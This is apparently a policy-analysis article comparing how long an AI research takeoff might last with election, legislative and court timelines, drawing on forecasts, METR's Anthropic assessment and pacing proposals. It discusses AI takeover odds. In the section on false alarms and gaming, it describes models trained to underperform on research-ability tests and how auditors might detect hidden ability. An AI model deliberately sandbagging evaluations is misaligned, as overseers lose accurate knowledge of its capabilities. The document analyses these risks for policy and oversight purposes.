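Small changes in a model can also greatly change the takeoff length it predicts. A November model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, divides research taste into two skills: predicting which small experiments will also work at full scale, and judging whether a better score reflects a better model. Feedback on the second skill is slow and hard to trust, so the model assumes that AI improves at it only a sixth as fast as at the first. It predicts a Top-Expert-Dominating AI in February 2029, or in June 2027 if AI improves at both skills equally fast.

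Those 20 months equal L and R combined. Adding 20 months to a one-year takeoff would raise the chance of a completed correction from zero to 50 percent. Mowshowitz similarly writes that, in exponential growth, small differences in the rate of acceleration can greatly change when things happen.

### How far does a takeoff have to go?

A takeoff's length also depends on how much progress it has to include. Forethought's simulations measure years' worth of progress rather than whether AI has reached a particular ability. If three years' worth were enough to reach superintelligence, and the fast period began at once, Forethought's results would imply that at least 42 percent of takeoffs contain no federal election and at least 57 percent end without a completed correction. If superintelligence required ten years' worth, these minimums would fall to about one in eight and just under one in five.

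These figures are minimums because they count only takeoffs that finish within a year. Forethought also left out new chips, which would shorten some of the longer takeoffs.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI risk, argues that "AGI" and "superintelligence" are too slippery to measure a takeoff with. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes counting how many years of progress in physical technology, such as batteries and robots, fit into one calendar year after AI automates the intellectual work of science. She describes three views:

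- On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology barely changes. Inventions that would have taken people centuries then follow within months, weeks or even days.
- On the slow view, the feedback loop needs automated factories as well as automated researchers, so it takes years. Some physical effects appear before AI can do all of the science.
- Sceptics expect automated science to speed up progress modestly, or merely to keep it from slowing down. They expect no takeoff.

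The sensitivity table changes one assumption at a time, but in Cotra's comparison D and L change together. On the fast view, the takeoff is short and outsiders have little to see, so D is small and L may be large. On the slow view, D is large and L could be close to zero, because people would notice new factories before AI research was fully automated. The two views therefore differ by more than any single row of the table shows. A six-month takeoff with a six-month delay leaves no time to act, while a five-year takeoff with no delay leaves ample time for a congressional election and a law.

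Better measurements may not soon settle how long a takeoff would last. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected little new evidence on takeoff speeds within a year, and thought disputes over how to model a takeoff mattered more than particular parameter values. METR's November 2026 estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic has since brought forward many forecasts of when a takeoff will begin. It is weaker evidence about how long one would last, since that depends on what happens after AI does all the research.

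### Adding laws, budgets and courts

Bills and lawsuits have no T, because they can begin on almost any day. The current Congress enacted 101 laws in its first 534 days, or about one every five days, according to Legis1, which reports on Congress. The comparison is therefore between the length of the takeoff and the time the bill or lawsuit takes.

The next table applies both kinds of comparison, under the generous assumption that everyone knows about the takeoff on the first day and starts work at once. "Outrun" means the takeoff always ends first, and "not outrun" means the institution always has time. "Depends on the start date" means a fixed date may or may not fall early enough.

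| Institution | Time assumed | 4 months | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House election | Every 2 years | Depends on the start date | Depends on the start date | Not outrun |
| US presidential election | Every 4 years | Depends on the start date | Depends on the start date | Depends on the start date |
| House election, then a new law in force | Every 2 years, plus 14 months | Outrun | Outrun | Depends on the start date |
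| Early British election, if the prime minister wants one | 43 days | Not outrun | Not outrun | Not outrun |
| Regular session of the Texas legislature | Every 2 years, for up to 140 days | Depends on the start date | Depends on the start date | Not outrun |
| US funding deadline | Every 1 October | Depends on the start date | Not outrun | Not outrun |
| Federal law with enough support (Laken Riley Act) | 23 days | Not outrun | Not outrun | Not outrun |
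| State AI law (New York's RAISE Act) | 22 months | Outrun | Outrun | Not outrun |
| First duties under the EU's AI Act | 45 months | Outrun | Outrun | Outrun |
| Significant federal agency rule, on average | About 4 years | Outrun | Outrun | Outrun |
| Interim court order | Hours to weeks | Not outrun | Not outrun | Not outrun |
| Final ruling at the pace of the steel seizure case | 55 days | Not outrun | Not outrun | Not outrun |
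| Final ruling at the pace of the tariff case | 312 days | Outrun | Not outrun | Not outrun |
| Civil trial in the fastest federal district | 16.4 months | Outrun | Outrun | Not outrun |
| Civil trial in Northern California | 36.9 months | Outrun | Outrun | Outrun |

The Texas row needs a slightly different formula because a session lasts months rather than a day. A takeoff misses the session only if it fits into the roughly 19 months between sessions. A four-month takeoff has a 64 percent chance of missing the session, and a one-year takeoff has a 31 percent chance.

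Even the two fastest federal trial courts would be too slow for a one-year takeoff. In 2025, the median civil trial came 16.4 months after filing in the Southern District of Florida and 17.9 months after filing in the Eastern District of Virginia (Tata 2026, *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them*). The median in the Northern District of California, which includes San Francisco and Silicon Valley, was 36.9 months in the year to September 2025 (U.S. Courts, *Table C-5. U.S. District Courts*). A typical suit filed there on the first day of a three-year takeoff would reach trial about a month after the takeoff ended.

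Secrecy leaves institutions much less time to respond. If the public learns of a takeoff six months after it starts, a four-month takeoff is over before the public knows, so it outruns every institution listed. A one-year takeoff leaves six months, so the tariff case would no longer finish in time, and the next funding deadline would have only an even chance of falling within that time. A three-year takeoff leaves 30 months, enough for the RAISE Act with eight months to spare.

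A shorter delay can matter a great deal in a short takeoff. If the public learned of a four-month takeoff after 80 days, about 42 days would remain. That would be enough time for Congress to pass a bill if it moved as fast as it did on the Laken Riley Act, but a British election would come a day too late, even if the prime minister called it immediately.

### Takeoffs that outrun every scheduled date

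Any takeoff of a year or longer includes a 1 October, the federal funding deadline, so it can't avoid every scheduled opportunity in the federal calendar. To miss both the funding deadline and the federal elections, a takeoff has to fit into one of two gaps in each two-year cycle, either the 11 months or so between an election and the following October or the 12 months from that October to the next. The month between the October deadline and the November election is too short to matter.

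A four-month takeoff has about a 62 percent chance of fitting into one of these gaps, and a six-month takeoff about 45 percent. If we again assume that every takeoff of less than a year lasts six months, Lifland's odds imply that about 14 percent of all takeoffs would contain neither a federal election nor the start of a financial year. The share would be lower in years when Congress passes short-term funding laws, since each creates another deadline.

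But a funding deadline gives Congress little power over a laboratory that private investors pay for. Counting only elections that can lead to a new law, the lengths fall into four ranges:

- **Under 12 months.** The takeoff can miss every scheduled date. If it does contain an election, the winners have no time to pass a law.
- **12 to 20 months.** The takeoff contains a funding deadline and probably an election, but it still ends before an election can produce a binding change.
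- **20 to 44 months.** The start date decides. The chance of a completed correction rises from zero to certainty over these two years.
- **Over 44 months.** The takeoff always contains a congressional election that comes late enough for voters to understand the problem and early enough for the winners to act.

These limits are calculated from L, R and T, so they change if the delays do. If voters learned of the takeoff immediately, the last two limits would each fall by six months, to 14 and 38 months. If the point of no return came six months before the takeoff ended, both would rise by six months.

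### Why interim court orders are faster

Several institutions in the table can act within weeks, but most of them need the cooperation of people already in power. A fast federal law needs broad support in Congress and normally the president's signature, and an early British election needs a willing prime minister. If those people were using AI to entrench themselves, or did not think there was a problem, these fast procedures would not help anyone else.

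An interim court order needs one plaintiff with standing and one judge. The plaintiff can file on any day of the year, so T does not matter. R can shrink to days or even hours, because the judge only has to preserve the status quo and can decide the dispute later. Of the three quantities that make elections slow, only L remains, so an order can arrive in time if someone learns of a takeoff a few weeks before it ends.

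The same shortcut makes these orders fragile. A federal restraining order normally lasts at most 28 days, less than a quarter of a four-month takeoff. A preliminary injunction can last longer, but a higher court can suspend it within a day, as happened in the steel seizure case. Judges can also be slow to rule. Florida's wait of more than six weeks for an emergency order against OpenAI would take up over a third of a four-month takeoff.

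An order that survived could do more than protect one plaintiff, because a halt in research delays the end of the takeoff but not the political calendar. If an injunction stopped the research for six months during a two-year takeoff, the takeoff would last 30 months, and the chance of a completed correction would rise from 17 to 42 percent.

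## What would a takeoff in 2027 meet on the calendar?

A takeoff that began in mid-2027 would have to last about 16 months to include a federal election. If it lasted four months or a year, it would begin and end under President Trump and the Congress elected in November 2026. If it lasted 30 months, it would include the election of 7 November 2028, but the winners would have less than a year to act before it ended. Several forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, mostly because of an assessment that METR published two days after the 2026 midterms.

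### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave the team free use of its models.

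METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where a tester can check the answer.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

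People outside Anthropic could easily have missed the acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it becomes clear only when the company's unreleased models are added to the data. Data from the public models alone could also fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

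Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which would help predict how long a takeoff might last. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public cannot verify that finding.

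### Why a doubling could mean more than it seems

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

If software and additional computing power each normally supply half of the progress, and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

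If labour and experiments matter equally in a standard economic formula for software progress, making that progress 2 to 3 times faster requires labour to speed up by the square of that, or about 4 to 9 times. Improvements also get harder to find as research advances, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

The calculation depends on how well research labour can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle. But if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, an extreme shortage of experiments looks less likely, because extra labour could hardly have sped up software progress this much if it were useless without more frontier experiments.

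Anthropic's policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In documents for its stock market listing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, though Cotra thinks it had already met it.

METR raised a similar doubt about an early warning threshold in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. METR published this judgement 113 days after that date, a delay almost as long as a four-month takeoff.

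Anthropic also publishes a direct measure of automation, estimating that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic relied on ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of the year. The last few tasks may be much harder to automate, so the trend is a weak guide to when automation will reach 100 percent.

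### The forecasts for 2027

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

This was a large change. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put his 50 percent date for a SAR at the end of 2028. From METR's results, the forecasters estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November. It put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

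They used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's result | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each gain in ability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
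| Use Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them draw on data from one company. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just failed a test. Keeping only the simulations that match METR's result means relying on a small set of runs that had a low probability under the model. The predicted date moved later when the forecasters also required a smaller effect in May, to match the earlier evidence. Some of the simple trends could instead give dates that are too late, because they leave out any further speed-up from automation.

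Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He considers it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027, and warns against plans that fail if the crucial events come later. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, which would be between May and November 2027, counting from mid-November 2026.

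A takeoff that starts early could still last years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and to match the best experts in every field in 2030 or earlier. If the second milestone came in 2030, the two would be about three years apart, with the 2028 election in between.

### Reasons to doubt a start in 2027

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. Google also reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

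The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing abilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). In a Financial Times interview, he also credited it for the faster pace of releases (Faridi, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

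The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but they may partly reflect different definitions. The News International describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. AI could do that usefully without greatly speeding up the whole process. Kavukcuoglu's remark is weaker evidence than the October report because it came without a measurement. A takeoff could also begin at a single company, so slow progress at Google would not rule out a fast start at Anthropic.

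Eryk Salvaggio's main objection in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) is that models are tested on the same kind of computer-checked problems they are trained on. Models have improved greatly at these problems, including writing code, but Salvaggio argues that this does not show they are gaining the other skills that self-improvement needs.

He cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine learning meeting. The people who wrote the papers graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they kept using approaches that were obviously failing and made poor use of feedback.

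This result doesn't contradict METR's estimate, because people at Anthropic still choose the questions and decide when to give up on an idea. It matters more for forecasting a SAR, which would have to do both itself. AI could double the pace of research for years without becoming a SAR, or the next few models could have the missing skills. METR's researchers heard of "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon make important autonomous contributions.

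Salvaggio also points out that METR published its assessment two weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had a financial reason to welcome evidence of rapid progress and controlled which evidence readers could see, though METR drew the conclusions.

### The calendar from 2027 to 2029

If the forecasters are right, the midterms on 3 November 2026 were the last federal election before AI takes over AI research. Voters did not have METR's assessment when they voted.

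| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | Terms of the new Congress begin |
| 12 January to 31 May 2027 | Regular session of the Texas legislature |
| April to early May 2027 | French presidential election |
| Late June or early July 2027 | The US Supreme Court normally finishes its term |
| Mid-September 2027 | California's legislature finishes its work for the year |
| 1 October 2027 | US financial year begins |
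| 4 October 2027 | New Supreme Court term begins |
| 2 November 2027 | Elections in several states |
| January 2028 | Most state legislatures return, but not that of Texas |
| 1 October 2028 | US financial year begins |
| 2 October 2028 | New Supreme Court term begins |
| 7 November 2028 | Election for president, the whole House and a third of the Senate |
| 3 January 2029 | Terms of the next Congress begin |
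| 20 January 2029 | The next president takes office |

The new Democratic Congress will face Trump's veto until January 2029, but it can demand documents immediately. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the evidence that the company removed from METR's assessment.

Every state legislature holds a regular session in 2027, including the four that meet only in odd-numbered years. California will have a new governor from 4 January because Gavin Newsom is term-limited. A California bill that moved as fast as SB 53 would become law in September 2027 and take effect in January 2028. Legislators would have to introduce it at the start of 2027, before they could know whether a takeoff was about to begin.

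France's constitution requires the first round of the presidential election to take place 20 to 35 days before Emmanuel Macron's term ends on 13 May 2027. That leaves two Sundays, 11 and 18 April, with any second round two weeks later. French voters will therefore have METR's findings before they choose, unlike Americans in 2026. The next regular presidential election would be in 2032. If the new president called an early parliamentary election in June 2027, the National Assembly could not be dissolved again until June 2028.

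Kentucky and Mississippi elect governors on 2 November 2027, and Louisiana elects one that autumn on a different schedule. Virginia and New Jersey elect both chambers of their legislatures. These elections can have little effect on the leading laboratories, which are in California. Virginia's matters most because the state has the world's largest concentration of data centres, but its new legislators do not take office until January 2028.

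### Three takeoffs that begin on 1 July 2027

Suppose a company automates its AI research on 1 July 2027, an illustrative date within the range in the AI Futures Project's table. By then, the Texas legislative session is over, French voters have chosen their president, and the Supreme Court is about to begin its summer break. Suppose the public learns of the takeoff 80 days later, on 19 September, after about as long as it took to learn of the wiki incident.

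A **four-month** takeoff ends on 1 November, one day before the state elections. When the public learns of it, California's legislature has just finished for the year, and Congress has less than two weeks to prevent a lapse in government funding. Democrats could refuse to pass a spending bill unless it restricted AI research, but they would have to write the restrictions within days.

A bill that moved as fast as the Laken Riley Act could become law by 12 October, if Trump agreed to sign it. Otherwise, the best chance would be an emergency court order. A lawsuit filed on 19 September that moved as fast as the steel seizure case would produce a final ruling on 13 November, 12 days too late.

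A **twelve-month** takeoff ends on 1 July 2028, about four months before the federal election. By then the public has known about it for more than nine months, so lack of time to understand the problem is no longer the main obstacle for voters. They can choose party nominees in early 2028, and candidates can promise to restrict AI, but none of the winners takes office before the takeoff is over.

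People already in office have more options. Most state legislatures meet in early 2028. If California's legislators introduced a bill in January and it moved at SB 53's pace, it would not take effect until January 2029, so they would need a much faster procedure. The courts could finish an unusually fast case. A final ruling would come in November 2027 at the pace of the steel seizure case, with more than seven months to spare, but at the pace of the tariff case it would come on 27 July 2028, almost four weeks too late.

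A **thirty-month** takeoff ends on 1 January 2030. When voters elect a president and Congress in November 2028, they have known about the takeoff for more than 13 months and have had time to choose nominees with clear positions on it. The new Congress takes office 18 months into the takeoff, with 363 days left. A federal law that needed a full 12 months from then would take effect on 3 January 2030, two days after the takeoff ends.

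A difference of two days is too small to matter in a calculation this rough. A law that took a month less would arrive in time, but it would be too late again if the point of no return came a few months before the end of the takeoff. Unlike the midterms, the 2028 election will also replace the president, because Trump cannot serve a third term. If one party won the presidency and both chambers, it would not have to worry about a veto, though it would normally still need 60 votes in the Senate.

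In Europe, Germany's next regular election is due in early 2029, the European Parliament's in June that year and Britain's by 15 August. The winners could regulate how companies use AI in their countries but would have little direct authority over research in California.

### The same takeoffs one year later

Moving the start to 1 July 2028 changes which elections fall within the takeoff and how much voters know when they take part.

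| Start | Length | End | Federal elections during the takeoff | Time left for newly elected members of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | 4 months | 1 November 2027 | None | None |
| 1 July 2027 | 12 months | 1 July 2028 | None | None |
| 1 July 2027 | 30 months | 1 January 2030 | November 2028 | 12 months |
| 1 July 2028 | 4 months | 1 November 2028 | None | None |
| 1 July 2028 | 12 months | 1 July 2029 | November 2028 | 6 months |
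| 1 July 2028 | 30 months | 1 January 2031 | November 2028 and November 2030 | 24 months after the first election, none after the second |

The four-month takeoff now ends six days before the federal election. If the point of no return came after the election, voters could still respond at the polls, but the next president would not take office until 80 days after the takeoff ended.

The 12-month takeoff now includes an election and a change of president. If the delay is the same as before, the public learns of the takeoff on 19 September 2028, seven weeks before the vote. By then the parties have chosen their candidates, and some Americans are about to start voting by post. The winners have about six months in office before the takeoff ends, which is long enough to pass an emergency law but not one that moves at SB 53's pace.

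The 30-month takeoff contains two elections, but neither fits the earlier definition of a completed correction. The first comes four months in, before voters have had the assumed six months to learn and judge. The winners of the second take office two days after the takeoff ends. The later start might still be better for democratic control, because the president and Congress elected in 2028 would have almost two years to act, even if AI had played little part in their campaigns.

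Lifland's December 2025 odds suggest how much the start year matters, provided the start date marks the arrival of an Automated Coder. If durations are spread evenly within each of his groups, about 35 percent of takeoffs that start on 1 July 2027 end before the next federal election, compared with about 11 percent of those that start on 1 July 2028. But the later start raises the share that end without a completed correction from about 53 percent to at least 60 percent, because the 2028 election comes too soon for informed voting.

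A shift of a few months in the start date also matters. A takeoff starting in February 2027, the earliest date in the AI Futures Project's table, would need to last 21 months to reach the 2028 election, while one starting in mid-2028, the latest date, would need to last only about four.

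## Can response times be shortened or a takeoff slowed?

Legislators could decide in advance what happens when AI reaches a measurable threshold, so they would not need a new vote during a takeoff. They could also slow AI research so that a takeoff lasted long enough for voters, legislators and judges to respond. Either approach needs a law or an international agreement, and as of early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the proposals below.

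### Deciding before a takeoff begins

A law can set a condition and prescribe what happens once someone certifies that the condition has been met. In 1892, the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that required the president to suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and other goods from any country whose own tariffs he judged unfair. Congress had already chosen the response, so it did not have to vote again.

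An AI law could limit the computing power a company uses to improve AI once the company crosses the threshold MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, which is AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Suppose each leading company reported its figure every month, an auditor had two weeks to certify it, and the limit took effect immediately on certification. The limit would then apply within about six weeks of the company crossing the threshold. With quarterly reports and 90 days for certification, it could take six months, by which time a four-month takeoff would be over.

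Legislators could instead set a start date for the limit, but nobody knows which date to choose. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave median dates for an Automated Coder that ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

Chan and colleagues argue that preparations must come before an intelligence explosion because legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish. They suggest preparing emergency plans, ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres, and limits on how much AI's abilities may increase within a given period.

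IFP, a think tank, proposes an "if-then" version in which the government would first identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the capacity to regulate well later. These plans would cost companies little if no takeoff came, which should make them easier to pass than an immediate limit.

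### Default rules and a joint committee

In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Karen Kornbluh (2026), a former US ambassador to the OECD, proposes an expert agency with specific duties, firm deadlines and default rules that a missed deadline would trigger automatically. She takes the idea from hazardous waste law. In 1984, Congress passed bans on the land disposal of untreated hazardous waste that would take effect in stages unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards by certain dates.

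A significant federal rule takes about four years on average, and a company that dislikes the rule gains from every month of delay. If a strict default applied after six months, the company would want the agency to finish on time. Senator Mark Kelly's plan, which would have government experts define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards each requires, also sets a six-month deadline.

Kornbluh also wants to let citizens and state attorneys general enforce the rules in court, which would help if a president declined to do so. A bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use. These testers could tell the government about a takeoff while it was still inside a company.

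The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a temporary committee, with members from both chambers, to address automated AI research. A single committee could keep a bill from waiting in several others, but it would save far more time if Congress also guaranteed the committee's bill a vote.

In August 2011, Congress gave a joint committee until 23 November to agree on ways to cut the budget deficit. Both chambers would then have had to vote on the committee's bill by 23 December, without amendments. If the committee failed, automatic spending cuts would follow. It failed, and the cuts began in March 2013, two months later than planned because Congress had postponed them. Later laws softened the cuts, and no Congress can stop a later one from weakening automatic measures like these. Even this fast procedure allowed 143 days before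 the final votes, which is longer than a four-month takeoff.

A commission would probably be slower. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) recommends one with members from outside government, and also recommends putting independent reviewers inside AI companies right away. It cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent for the commission. Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002 and passed the main reforms based on its work about 25 months later. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) recommends that Congress rebuild the technology assessment office it closed in 1995, so that legislators would not have to start learning about AI during an emergency.

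### False alarms, gaming and abuse

A law that took effect when AI progress doubled in speed would have been hard to apply in November 2026, because METR's estimate for Anthropic was close to that threshold but very uncertain. An auditor who had to decide whether the threshold had been met could easily have been wrong.

Legislators could limit the harm from a false alarm by setting two thresholds. Crossing the lower one could bring auditors into the company and require more frequent reports, and only crossing the higher one would limit research. That limit could expire after 90 days unless the auditor certified the figures again. A false alarm would then delay progress by a few months, which is less serious than missing a real one and possibly losing the last chance to correct the problem.

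The figures also have to be recent. The share of Anthropic's research that AI led rose so quickly in 2026 that the entire rise could have happened between two yearly reports.

Companies would have reasons to appear to be below the threshold, and could do so by keeping a person nominally in charge of each project or by training their models to do badly on tests of research ability. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that auditors could detect deliberate underperformance by giving a model extra training on research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears. AI auditors could also search the company's research for signs that it had trained a model to underperform. A law that combined several measures would be harder to game than one that relied on a single percentage.

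The government could abuse a trigger too. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let officials slow every company except a favoured one. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration already blocks releases of leading models without specifying its criteria. Kornbluh describes the government's testing as voluntary but secret. If either account is right, a published threshold would leave officials less room for favouritism.

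A president who expected to benefit from a takeoff might instead prevent certification. Having an independent agency certify would offer limited protection, because the Supreme Court has let presidents fire the heads of most such agencies at will, as Kornbluh notes. Congress could reverse the default, so that the limit applied unless an auditor certified that the company was below the threshold. Courts could then enforce the limit even if nobody in the executive branch acted.

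### Slowing American companies

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that each company might accept a general slowdown but finds it hard to slow down alone, because the first to do so could lose its position to the others.

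The AI Futures Project responded with four options:

- **A pause.** Companies would have to use all of their computing power to serve customers, leaving none to train new models.
- **Minimum shares.** Companies might have to use 70 percent of their computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research. They would publish nearly all of the code and results from the safety research.
- **Older models.** Companies could use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least, for example, nine months earlier.
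- **A risk limit.** Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum.

The project would start with the simplest measure and move towards the risk limit, with either minimum shares or the rule on older models as the step in between. It thinks the government could require a pause almost immediately, though some of the other measures may need Congress's approval.

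A minimum share for safety research is hard to enforce because regulators can't easily tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable. Requiring companies to publish the results is meant to solve this problem. A company that passed off capabilities research as safety research would pay the full cost but share the benefits with its rivals, so it would have little reason to do it.

The rule on older models could also let the public learn what a model can do before it starts speeding up the development of its successors, because companies would probably release the model before they could use it in their own research.

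The risk limit is the most flexible, but it depends on judgements that companies could influence and a hostile government could misuse. In the project's example, a full-speed takeoff from an Automated Coder to a TED-AI lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of AI takeover. The project estimates that regulation could reduce this chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that means an average limit of roughly 1 percent a month. The project acknowledges that this is far higher than the risks regulators allow in aviation.

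*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published in November, sets out a more detailed plan. Each company would record every job on its chips, work out what share of its computing power goes towards making AI more capable, and publish the figures after an independent audit. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping that share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this would probably not prevent an AI takeover by itself, and that governments should therefore use the year to agree on something more durable.

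### How much longer would the takeoff last?

A cap that starts before a takeoff mainly postpones it. The AI Futures Project expects early pacing to delay an Automated Coder more than it lengthens the period afterwards. A later start can still help, because a 12-month takeoff that began in July 2028 instead of July 2027 would include a federal election, and a state law that moved as fast as SB 53 could be in force by the time the takeoff began.

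Once a takeoff is under way, the effect of a cap depends on how much research slows when it has fewer chips. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable. Cutting that to 15 percent leaves less than a quarter as much. If the cut reduced only the number of AI researchers, Forethought's median assumption implies that progress would slow by a factor of about 1.5:

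(64 / 15)^0.3 ≈ 1.5

A 12-month takeoff would then last about 18 months. But a cap would also reduce the number of experiments. If progress slowed in proportion to the chips available, the same takeoff would last about 51 months. With the delays assumed earlier, a correction through a new Congress could never be completed during an 18-month takeoff but always could during a 51-month one. This calculation leaves out new chips, which would shorten both takeoffs.

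Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive a stronger dependence on chips, under assumptions that rule out a software intelligence explosion. They find that growth in METR's time horizon must be proportional to growth in computing power, so halving the growth in computing power would halve the growth in the time horizon. Limits on chips would therefore work best when a takeoff would probably be long anyway.

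In the AI Futures Project's model, a fixed cap on computing power adds the most time early, while AI is less capable. The rule on older models slows progress more as AI becomes more capable, which is when the project thinks extra time is most valuable. This rule also affects fast takeoffs more than slow ones.

ronbodkin proposes a different limit, which would require people to understand and take responsibility for AI's research. The pace would then depend partly on how quickly people could understand the work.

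### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a more ambitious proposal, Plan A, as a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, and the world delays it until 2040. The project recommends this plan but does not predict that governments will adopt it. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

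Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, explains how it would work:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They locate existing chips through sales records and the large amounts of electricity that data centres use. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent.
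3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that each side can inspect.
4. They raise a shared ceiling on AI's abilities in stages, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant people. These AI systems spend several years working out how to make superintelligence safe.

Five congressional elections, two of them in presidential years, would fall between the deal and the start of 2040. Companies would also have to publish all their AI research, so voters would not have to wait for a leak to learn about it.

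The deal would have to survive those elections. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts the chance that it would collapse or seriously weaken before 2040 at about 50 percent. By then, countries might have accumulated huge numbers of chips, so a collapse could lead to a very fast takeoff. To discourage either side from breaking the deal, the plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat, similar to nuclear deterrence, to destroy computing power.

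### Bills in Congress and the Manchester Compact

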